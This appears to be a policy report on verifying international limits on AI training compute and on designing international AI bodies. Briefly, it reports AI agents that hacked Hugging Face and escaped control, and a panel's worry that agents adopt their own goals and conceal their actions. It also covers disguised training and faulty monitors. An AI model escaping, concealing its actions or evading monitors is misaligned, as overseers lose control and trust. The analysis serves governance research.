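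The Chip Security Act, an American bill, would require some way of verifying whether exported chips have been illegally diverted. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) reports that Congress was negotiating it in November 2026 as part of the annual defence bill. The version that a House committee passed in March gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. That month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do it.

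Estimates of the cost of location verification have become less optimistic. In 2024 IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that a purely software-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", but for a larger system in which a trusted third party runs the servers and inspectors follow up leads. CSET thinks such a system would help enforce export controls, but that its shortcomings have had too little attention.

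### Watching known data centres

Inspectors visiting a data centre can compare its chips with the register, look for undeclared cables and check the camera footage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as "currently deployable", but notes that they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Visits should be random or at short notice. The Chip Security Act would permit on-site audits as one of several methods. Rehman criticises the bill for describing them only as "periodic", which would allow visits that a site could prepare for.

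Inspections are most conclusive when the chips are supposed to be off. Inspectors can cut the power, seal the equipment and keep checking that it stays off, while learning almost nothing about the owner's models. If the chips are running, inspectors cannot tell by looking at them whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

Inspectors can also check a record of the data that enters and leaves an AI cluster. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to make this record. It turns each piece of data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure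 facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

The design takes account of distrust on both sides. An optical splitter, a passive piece of glass that divides a beam of light, gives the operator a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so the operator can confirm that they are receiving only hashes. The random checks are also efficient. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one:

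1 − (1 − 0.001)³²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.96

This holds for any number of records. The gateway is meant to stop results from leaving over the network unrecorded, so it works only if guards or cameras also watch for other ways out. It would not detect forbidden work that stays inside the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Working out what declared chips are doing

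Inspectors do not have to understand every calculation if they can show that the computing time they have not verified is too little for a forbidden one. In this method, which Baker and colleagues call compute accounting, inspectors add up the hours all the chips were available, subtract the hours they have verified, and check whether the remainder would be enough for a forbidden calculation.

The lower the cap, the more of a data centre's computing time inspectors have to account for. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about 694,000 hours to perform 10²⁴ operations. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP using less than 1% of that time. Inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of it. With a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, the same data centre would need almost the whole month, so inspectors'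 accounting could be much rougher.

One way to verify declared hours is to repeat a sample of the work. The operator hands over records of a job, and a secure facility reruns a randomly chosen part to see whether it gets the same result. As Scher explains, a match suggests that the rest is genuine too. This takes much less computing than repeating the whole job. However, the facility would have to handle some of the most valuable models in the world, so both governments would need to be sure that it could not leak them. Harack and colleagues propose building a data centre for these checks, with hardware and software that both sides have verified.

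Power use gives rougher evidence but reveals much less about the operator's work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of a single H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The operator would declare that the chip was idle or doing inference (running a finished model). Kimpson taught a program to recognize the current during this declared work and raise an alarm at anything else. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically after 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

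Unlike earlier methods, this one needs no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson cites a study in which a program that learned from such examples was 98% accurate overall but caught only 43% of training disguised in one way it had not seen before. The new result is encouraging, though it comes from one chip and a model with only 168 million parameters. False alarms would also be a problem in a large data centre. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 an hour. Because large training runs need many chips, inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips behaving strangely at once, but this would require further testing.

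A simpler method would be to put one power meter on a whole data centre. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this pattern and detected at least 96% of undisguised training. Over a day, they also detected at least 87% of runs that used the strongest of eight disguises tested. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result, so cheating could be expensive even when the meter missed it. But other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off false alarms, and nobody had yet tested the method on a real data centre's power supply.

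Governments could also make large training runs impractical by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. If the groups had to exchange data after every training step, a model with 100 billion parameters would need roughly 200 gigabytes per exchange. At 100 megabytes per second, that would take over half an hour, but the connections could still easily carry the model's text responses to users. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would become less effective if developers found ways to train with less communication between groups.

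Chips that logged their own work would provide the most detailed evidence, but the American and Chinese governments would both have to trust them. An American inspector would worry that the Chinese owner had tampered with the chips, and the owner would worry about what the American designer had built into them. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in one of its chips. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one kind of secure add-on for existing chips in less than two years. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten still described the methods for monitoring declared chips as unfinished.

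### Finding undeclared sites

An H100 chip uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a site with 10,000 of them draws about 10 megawatts, as much as a town. It also needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, in one test, a program examining satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Smaller sites have cooling equipment like that of hotels and hospitals, and their electricity use doesn't stand out either. One open study with four small sites is weak evidence, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

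Satellites could miss a site with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size they reliably find, and such a site would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden sites is the part of verification most likely to fail as dangerous models come to need less compute. But if inspectors track every new chip, they only have to find the chips that were already unaccounted for when the agreement began.

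A government that suspects a particular building contains a data centre can ask for a challenge inspection, which the other side has agreed in advance to allow. The inspectors can then establish whether the data centre exists. They may also see something unrelated that the host wants to keep secret, such as a weapons laboratory, so a refusal does not prove that the host is cheating. Challenge inspections also depend on good information about where to look, and governments that rely on spies for it may be unwilling to show other countries their evidence.

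Whistleblowers can report things that no sensor measures, and they need no new technology. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one of them will is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

With 20 people it is only 18%. The figure would probably be lower in real projects, because their managers would choose loyal staff and a government could threaten all of them at once. Baker and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how effective whistleblowing would be. They favour narrow programmes in which staff report to inspectors rather than the public, which would also protect trade secrets. In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed a bill to create a whistleblower programme on chip smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The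 programme would help enforce American export controls, but it would not protect an engineer in a secret Chinese or American laboratory who wanted to report a breach of a treaty.

### Three checks and a shared blind spot

Several independent checks can together catch most violations even if each one misses many. Suppose a power meter, a network recorder and a chip's own log each catch half of all violations. The chance that all three miss a given violation is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, so together they catch 87.5%.

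But all three devices are in declared data centres. Suppose that 40% of violations happen at hidden sites, where none of them can detect anything. To catch half of all violations, each device must catch five-sixths of those at declared sites. Together they then catch

0.6 × (1 − (1/6)³) ≈ 60%

A fourth device in the same buildings could add almost nothing, because the three already catch over 99% of violations there. A whistleblower programme that caught half of all violations, wherever they happened, would raise the overall share caught to about 80%. Governments should therefore spend any additional money on a different kind of evidence, even if it is weaker on its own.

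A mistake in setting up a monitor can also create a blind spot. Kimpson showed this by leaving recordings of an idle chip out of the examples of declared work used to train a monitor. In one version, the monitor raised an alarm nearly all the time the chip was idle, so anyone would notice the error. In another, the idle recordings were still used to set the alarm threshold. That monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training but raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working perfectly.

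Inspectors can find such a fault by running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged all of this training, and the faulty one flagged 0.17%. If a hundred data centres used the same faulty settings, their monitors would all miss the same training, so inspectors should test each monitor regularly.

### Whether detection comes in time

Detection prevents a violation only if the alarm, the investigation and the response together take less time than the violation does. The time available depends on how many chips the violator has and how much compute the forbidden model needs.

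| H100s in use | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | About 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | About 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm within a day, inspectors take five days to confirm it, and governments take two weeks to agree on a response, for a total of 20 days. Governments could then stop a run on 1,000 chips before it reached 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would be more than two weeks too late to stop one on 10,000 chips. They could stop a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in time in all three cases.

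It is therefore harder to stop developers from breaching a low cap, but a breach may also do less harm. Dozens of existing models are already above 10²⁴ FLOP, and another would hardly be a disaster. Governments mainly need to act before a training run produces a dangerous model. The gap between the legal limit and the compute needed to train such a model gives them time, which is a good argument for a low cap, although better training methods will shrink the gap. At a declared site, inspectors could act within hours if the agreement let them cut the power as soon as they confirmed a violation.

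Hidden sites take longer to find. If intelligence agencies had a 10% chance each month of discovering a site with 10,000 chips, they would find it within nine months about 61% of the time. If they missed it, the site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP soon afterwards. Seizing the chips after that would not remove the danger, because the finished model fits on a few drives. The best chance of catching such a project comes earlier, while its builders are obtaining chips, finding electricity and installing equipment. This can take months or years, so a reliable chip register could give more warning than a monitor that detects training within three seconds.

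### Why research bans are harder to check

MIRI's draft agreement bans some research as well as large training runs. Scher, who helped write it, said in 2025 that verifying this ban looked "pretty hard" and was one of the plan's weak points.

Research into better training methods is harder to monitor than chips, which are scarce, expensive and countable. A new method can begin as a few lines of code on a laptop, and testing it may take only an experiment small enough that the agreement allows anyone to run it. Inspectors might learn from a power meter that the experiment involved training, but not whether its purpose was to improve a medical model or to get closer to superintelligence. They can compare a data centre's chip-hours with its declared work, but they have no similar total for the ideas of a country's scientists.

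Inspectors would have to rely mostly on evidence from and about people. Scher and colleagues propose interviews and whistleblowers, and inspectors could also look for leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing or change jobs. These signs are ambiguous, since people also stop publishing when they join a company or have a child. Interviews would expose more of a company's plans than power meters would, and an authoritarian government could misuse a list of researchers under suspicion. Baker and colleagues warn that better lie detectors could be abused too.

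AI agents now do part of the research, so a secret project that uses them needs fewer people and has fewer potential whistleblowers. But the agents run on chips and leave records of their instructions and results. If inspectors could examine these records at declared data centres without exposing trade secrets, they might detect some banned research that they would otherwise miss, though not work done on unregistered chips.

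### Checking how a deployed model behaves

Even if a government knows exactly how much compute a rival used to train a model, it may not know what the model will do. Scher and Thiergart treat checking models as a separate goal with its own difficulties.

Inspectors have to make sure that the model they test is the one in use. They can compare the hash of the tested model with that of the model serving customers. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so if the hashes match, the two files are the same. The test could run inside a protected part of a chip that executes only code both sides have approved, which would hide the model from the inspectors and the secret test questions from the developer. Nvidia's chips already have a feature of this kind, but Scher and Thiergart doubted that it would withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

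Even if the right model is tested securely, it may behave differently later. Its behaviour depends on the instructions, tools and data it receives, and frontier models often identify their situation as a possible test. Tests can also miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in a million conversations, a test with 3,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of finding it. If tens of millions of people used the model every day, the same failure would happen many times a day.

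To check how a model behaves in use, inspectors would have to know about every running copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping its weights inside closely monitored data centres, which is impossible for an open-weight model. An agreement could more easily require developers to run specified tests and fix any problems before release, as Baker and colleagues suggest. Inspectors could verify that the developer had run the tests on the right model, but safety researchers would have to determine whether the tests measure the danger.

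### What was ready and what it would cost

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that governments could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. If governments had begun in December 2026, the system would be ready at the end of 2031. The judgement that verification is achievable is more convincing for data centres that inspectors know about than for hidden ones, given what Koopmanschap and Barten later found about small sites.

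Governments could begin verification without waiting five years. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often take the place of missing technology, and Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuing access to the chips at first. Fewer people would need to be on site as better devices arrived. The early years would therefore be the most intrusive, and governments may find this the hardest part to accept.

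Inspections would cost little relative to the size of the AI industry. In 2023, researchers estimated that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centres of more than 10 megawatts worldwide, not all of them for AI. If 1,000 sites each needed ten inspectors at $200,000 a year, inspections would cost $2 billion a year, about twice the price of the chips needed to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. But the researchers also estimated that there were 10,000 to 30,000 sites above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. Inspecting all of these with the same staffing would cost between $20 billion and $60 billion a year. Most of them have no AI chips and would need only a brief check, but inspectors would first have to confirm that they have none.

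Export enforcement could be the first large trial of some of the methods. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) argues that governments could use it to test tools for later AI agreements. Such a trial would show whether location checks work on many chips in ordinary use. It would do less to build trust, because the checks would target China, which would have had no part in designing them.

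Joint research could address that problem. On 24 November 2026, Chinese and Western researchers discussed how the US and China could develop methods that both trust, in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* by Shih, Song and colleagues (2026). They concluded that existing methods vary in maturity and need more testing, with public authorities and industry involved. A sensible first project would be to put power meters and a network gateway on one small data centre in each country, run only harmless models there, and let each side's engineers try to defeat the other's equipment.

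## International bodies: panels, inspectorates and joint laboratories

Two governments could run a verification trial on one small data centre with little more than a contract, but a permanent system needs an organisation to employ the inspectors, decide what they look for and judge what they find. Governments could also ask such an organisation to assess the science, license models or even build them. As of December 2026, several international bodies can publish assessments of frontier AI, but none with worldwide reach can order a developer to stop.

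### Four institutions or seven models

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed four institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build advanced models and give more countries access to them. An AI Safety Project would do safety research. Several of the researchers worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, companies that such bodies would have to oversee.

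The Institute for Law & AI's review, *International AI Institutions*, covers 49 proposals and sorts them into seven models by function.

| Function | Ho and colleagues | *International AI Institutions* | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the evidence | Commission on Frontier AI | Scientific consensus-building | A UN panel and the International AI Safety Report |
| Agree on principles | Governance Organization | Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G20, AI summits, UN Global Dialogue |
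| Align national rules | Governance Organization | Coordination of policy and regulation | Safety institutes compared test methods |
| Inspect and forbid | Governance Organization, if it monitors compliance | Enforcement of standards or restrictions | Only proposed |
| Respond to emergencies | No separate body | Stabilisation and emergency response | Only proposed |
| Do research together | AI Safety Project | International joint research | No joint frontier laboratory |
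| Share the technology | Frontier AI Collaborative | Distribution of benefits and access | A Chinese-led organisation, not yet fully operating |

Ho and colleagues assign one organisation both to help countries and to check on them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already does both. Governments that want technical help then have a reason to let the agency in. But an agency that needs a government's goodwill for its advisory work may hesitate to accuse that government of cheating.

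### Panels that assess the evidence

Scientific panels read research and publish reports. Governments accept them fairly easily because they decide nothing.

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit in 2023. It summarises research on what general-purpose AI can do and what could go wrong, but does not recommend policies. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, leads the roughly 100 experts who write it. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

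Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's 40 members come from all regions and do not represent their governments. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Because Bengio leads both projects, governments should not treat agreement between the two as independent opinions.

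The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists seven fields covered by the report, including the economy, security, human rights and child safety. If the panel's members were divided evenly, each field would have fewer than six. By comparison, Ho and colleagues note that 234 scientists wrote one recent assessment for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and drew on 14,000 papers.

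The report describes a dilemma for governments, which need evidence before they regulate but may find that it is too late to act once the evidence is clear. According to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), the panel found that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months. Over a year, that means growth by a factor of between

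2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

A panel that reports once a year will always be describing much weaker systems than the ones in use.

Shorter reports can help. About two months after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the panel published an unedited version of a brief on the incident so that world leaders would have it at the General Assembly. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. Researchers had long warned that losing control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and Bengio said all three had come together in a real system. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity, but the panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do.

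The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, and one incident could not have justified such a prediction. The incident shows that an agent can escape and do harm, but not how often this would happen or whether people would fail to stop a more capable one. To estimate these risks, scientists would need records of near misses inside the companies, and the panel has no power to demand those records.

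Critics of an IPCC for AI expected this problem. *International AI Institutions* cites Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who point out that climate scientists have rich public data, whereas technology companies restrict access to theirs. Another critic, Huw Roberts, notes that almost two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC. Governments might also interfere. They approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, although any change has to agree with the scientists' underlying report. Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute the findings later, but it would slow an AI panel down, and the United States has already voted against the UN's AI panel.

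### What outside checkers can see

National AI safety institutes can test models themselves instead of relying on published research. Governments launched a network of these institutes in Seoul. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. They compare methods and sometimes test a model together. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which fits the American preference for measurement over regulation.

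The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would let this network of institutes pause AI development. That would be a large change, because most institutes can see a company's models only if the company agrees. Chatham House, a London think tank, doubts that voluntary promises of access will mean much without legal backing.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher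 risk. If METR is right, there will be less reason for reassurance as the models become more capable.

Anthropic had also left out of the public version some examples that led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who relied on the public version, as a scientific panel normally would, could have formed too favourable a view.

Suppose a company tests its monitoring system 50 times, and the system misses the problem in ten of the tests, a failure rate of 20%. If the company publishes only 25 of the tests, including two of the misses, readers see a failure rate of 8%, less than half the actual rate. The company may not intend to mislead anyone. Misses are often the most dangerous examples to publish because they could teach attackers, or future models, how to avoid detection.

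An international body could avoid this problem if it had a legal right to read the full version and publish its conclusions without the examples. METR did roughly that with Anthropic's cooperation, but another developer could refuse.

### An inspectorate modelled on the IAEA

A licensing or inspection agency collects declarations and evidence from sites and decides whether a project may continue. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and two colleagues proposed such an authority for superintelligence. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers meet safety standards, and restrict how they deploy and secure their models. PauseAI, a campaign group, wants an agency whose approval would be required for every training run above a certain size.

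Under most of these plans, a developer would register a large training run with its own government, which would pass the details to the agency. Inspectors would check the site and examine the results of safety tests. If they found a breach, they would report it to a board of member governments, which would decide what to do. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar, prefers such a board to an annual conference of all members because a board can supervise the agency continuously.

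The IAEA is an imperfect model for an AI inspectorate. Its inspectors look for missing nuclear material and treat about eight kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, an amount that has hardly changed in decades. The training compute needed for a dangerous model falls roughly threefold each year, so an AI agency would have to keep changing what it looks for. The IAEA also mostly inspects countries without nuclear weapons, because the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian sites they choose to offer. An AI agency with the same exemption would leave out the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are based.

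The IAEA also took a long time to become effective. Governments founded it in 1957, adopted its first inspection rules in 1961, gave it the leading role in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, and did not let it look more widely for undeclared activity until 1997. An AI agency that started work in 2028 and developed at the same pace would get its full powers in 2068.

Ho and colleagues describe lighter forms of supervision that could start sooner. In the lightest, countries report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. In an intermediate form, reviewers check whether a country has adopted good rules and enforces them. Inspections of data centres would be the most intrusive and the hardest to negotiate. Ian Stewart, a researcher on nuclear security, thinks the IAEA's advisory missions are a better precedent than its inspections. In these missions,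 experts visit at a country's invitation and assess whether its regulators can keep nuclear material secure. Similar missions for AI would need no treaty, but a government with something to hide would not invite them. Britain has already offered other countries its institute's help.

An agency would also struggle to decide what to supervise. Billions of people use AI, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and free to download. Ho and colleagues would limit the agency to systems that pose serious global risks, though they concede that the boundary is hard to draw. Setting standards internationally is slow, so they suggest that a small group of countries with frontier developers could deal with urgent risks first. However, countries left out at the start may be harder to recruit later.

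### Certifying countries instead of laboratories

Robert Trager, one of Ho's co-authors, proposed a scheme with other colleagues that would keep foreign inspectors out of most laboratories. As *International AI Institutions* describes it, an International AI Organization would set minimum standards for regulating civilian AI. Each country would write its own law and run its own regulator, and the organisation would assess whether these met the standards. Members would restrict imports from any country that failed, and from any country whose products relied on AI from an uncertified one.

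Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization reviews how well countries supervise their airlines, and other governments can ban flights from countries that do it badly. Using this approach for AI would expose fewer trade secrets, since the people reading a company's code would work for its own government. Countries without a competent regulator could ask the organisation to monitor their developers.

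Certification could also fill a gap in the EU's AI Act, which does not cover a model that a company never offers in the EU. A country's certificate would depend on how it supervises all its civilian developers, including those that use their models only for internal research. If American law left such research unregulated, every American exporter could lose access to members' markets. Military projects would remain outside the scheme.

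National regulators are the weak point. American officials let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and other countries largely accepted their certification. After the second of two crashes, in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. A regulator whose country is racing to build the most capable AI would be under much more pressure to approve domestic companies' products.

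Reviewers may also go easy on powerful countries. The Financial Action Task Force assesses countries' controls on money laundering. It has about 40 members, but more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards, partly because banks avoid places on its public list of weak performers. In 2016 it gave the United States the lowest possible rating for transparency about who owns companies, but never put the country on the list. Certification would probably work well on countries that need access to the American market, but less well on the United States itself.

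### Laboratories modelled on CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, opened in 1954 so that countries could share equipment that none could afford alone. It has more than 20 member states. People now use "CERN for AI" to mean at least three quite different projects.

The most modest kind of joint laboratory would do only safety research. Ho and colleagues' AI Safety Project would bring together leading researchers and give them computing power and access to companies' models. To prevent leaks, it would divide sensitive information among teams and limit what each researcher could do with a model. Chatham House adds that such a laboratory could produce things companies have little reason to pay for, such as shared tests and auditing tools. It could also offer researchers a career outside the large companies.

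According to both sources, the laboratory would depend on companies to let it study their best models, and it might draw safety researchers away from those companies, where they can see problems early. Divyansh Kaushik and Matt Korda, whom *International AI Institutions* cites among the critics, doubt that a huge government project would solve alignment. They argue that the Manhattan Project had one clear goal, whereas AI researchers do not agree on what alignment means or how to achieve it.

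A second kind of laboratory would build models. LAION, a German non-profit that publishes open data sets, proposed a public facility for the United States and its allies with at least 100,000 of the best chips. At the 2023 price of $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost $3 billion, roughly twice CERN's yearly budget. They could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. The facility should take less time to build than CERN's largest particle collider, which took more than a decade, because engineers can add chips in batches. But a laboratory that published its models openly, as LAION wants, would create the same dangers as any other open-weight developer.

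The most ambitious kind of joint laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Miotti proposes combining a cap on computing power with a Multilateral AGI Consortium, or MAGIC (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks). MAGIC would run a single secure facility and release breakthroughs only after showing that they were safe. The researcher Daniel Dewey suggested a similar monopoly but conceded that it might be politically impossible. The United States proposed an international monopoly on nuclear energy in 1946, but the Soviet Union rejected it.

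The case for a monopoly is that it removes the race. If ten competing laboratories each had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

A single laboratory could be nine times as dangerous as each of ten competing laboratories and still be slightly safer than all ten together. It could also wait for safety research without fearing that a competitor would overtake it. The calculation assumes that governments can enforce the ban on everyone else. If they cannot, the joint laboratory becomes an eleventh competitor, and a thief who broke into it could steal the best model in the world.

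### Whether a laboratory would distract from an inspectorate

Some campaigners for red lines think governments should set aside the idea of a joint laboratory for now. They argue that safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which more research cannot supply. In their view, governments would most likely fund a laboratory that tries to catch up with American companies. It would probably remain two or three generations behind and leave those companies' incentives unchanged. A laboratory that absorbed the leading companies while everyone else paused could make a real difference, but companies would resist it, and governments would need a ban and inspectors to keep others from competing. The campaigners therefore want governments to agree on red lines first and then create an inspectorate. They also worry that politicians will choose a laboratory because they would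 rather open one than impose a ban.

Defenders of a laboratory can answer that its research could give inspectors a sound basis for approving models. An agency that had to certify models as safe might have no such basis as long as nobody can ensure that models do what their developers intend. A laboratory could also make membership more attractive. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to the Frontier AI Collaborative's models to countries that accept stricter rules, although the models might then spread to people who would misuse them.

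Which body should come first depends on what the agreement forbids. To enforce a compute cap, inspectors need to count chips and account for their use, and a laboratory would contribute little. To enforce a rule that models must be safe, inspectors need tests that do not yet exist. The campaigners' objection to joint laboratories is persuasive when the laboratories would build frontier models, because building them costs billions and adds to the race. It is weaker against a small joint programme on testing and verification, which an inspectorate would need anyway.

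### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela among them, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Eight more signed at the end of July, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Georgia, another of the eight, has also signed the Council of Europe's convention, so a country can take part in both.

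China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). China was the first of the then 38 founding members to approve it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026), and the organisation was not yet fully operating. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. It will have its headquarters in Shanghai and operate outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026).

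The founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization mentions safety, but the organisation's planned work is mostly about spreading AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a group of mainly post-Soviet communications authorities, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. In *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, a report for China's state news agency, Sun and Zhou (2026) say its first priority is training and access for developing countries, and that joining will not place unnecessary constraints on any country's AI development.

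Under the two typologies, this is a body for sharing technology, with some coordination of standards. It has no inspectors and will not limit what Moonshot or any other Chinese company trains. It could still matter for safety if members agreed on pre-release tests for open-weight models, because many members will use Chinese models and Chinese developers would want their business. Nothing published by December 2026 suggested members planned to do this.

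The organisation also gives poorer countries something that Western proposals mostly promise for later. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

### Votes and vetoes

Guterres's principle is hard to apply to a body with real powers. At CERN, each member state has one vote in the council, which decides most matters by simple majority. Chatham House credits this with preventing any one country from abusing its position. The council suspended Russia's observer status in March 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But no country depends on CERN for its defence or its largest industry. The United States and China would be very unlikely to let a majority of other countries shut down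 their AI companies.

MIRI's draft agreement goes to the other extreme, initially giving only the United States and China seats on its Executive Council. An AI agency could copy the IAEA's compromise, a 35-member board that reserves some seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology and fills the rest by election, with a share for each region. An AI board could reserve seats for countries that have frontier developers or make essential chip equipment. This would bring in Taiwan's factories only if China accepted some form of representation for Taiwan.

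The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the board cannot agree. Suppose the United States and China must both consent to a decision, and each independently has a 50% chance of accepting a dangerous project and an 80% chance of accepting a safe one.

| Rule | Chance that a dangerous project goes ahead | Chance that a safe project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A project needs both governments' approval | 25% | 64% |
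| A project goes ahead unless both governments vote to stop it | 75% | 96% |

The same two vetoes make the body strict under the first rule and weak under the second. The default therefore matters more than the number of votes, and it would be a mistake for negotiators to spend months on the votes and leave the default until the end.

Real governments would not judge projects independently, since each would tend to favour its own companies. Under the first rule, China could block an American project because it was ahead, even if it was safe, and under the second, America could protect the same project by refusing to stop it. *International AI Institutions* summarises a proposal by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez in which member states would decide by a supermajority and developers could appeal to an arbitration board. An appeal could expose a refusal that had no safety grounds, if the developer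 was willing to show the arbitrators its evidence.

A powerful country can influence an organisation without holding a veto if it provides most of the funding. The United States was the World Health Organization's largest funder before it left in January 2026, and losing that money forced the organisation to cut staff. An AI agency could reduce this danger by capping each country's share of the budget and keeping a year's spending in reserve.

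### Capture by companies

Companies also have influence, because they know far more about their models than any regulator and can pay researchers several times what an international organisation can. Chatham House worries that they could capture a joint laboratory because it would depend on them for models, information and perhaps staff. Employees might also be reluctant to criticise a company they hoped to work for later.

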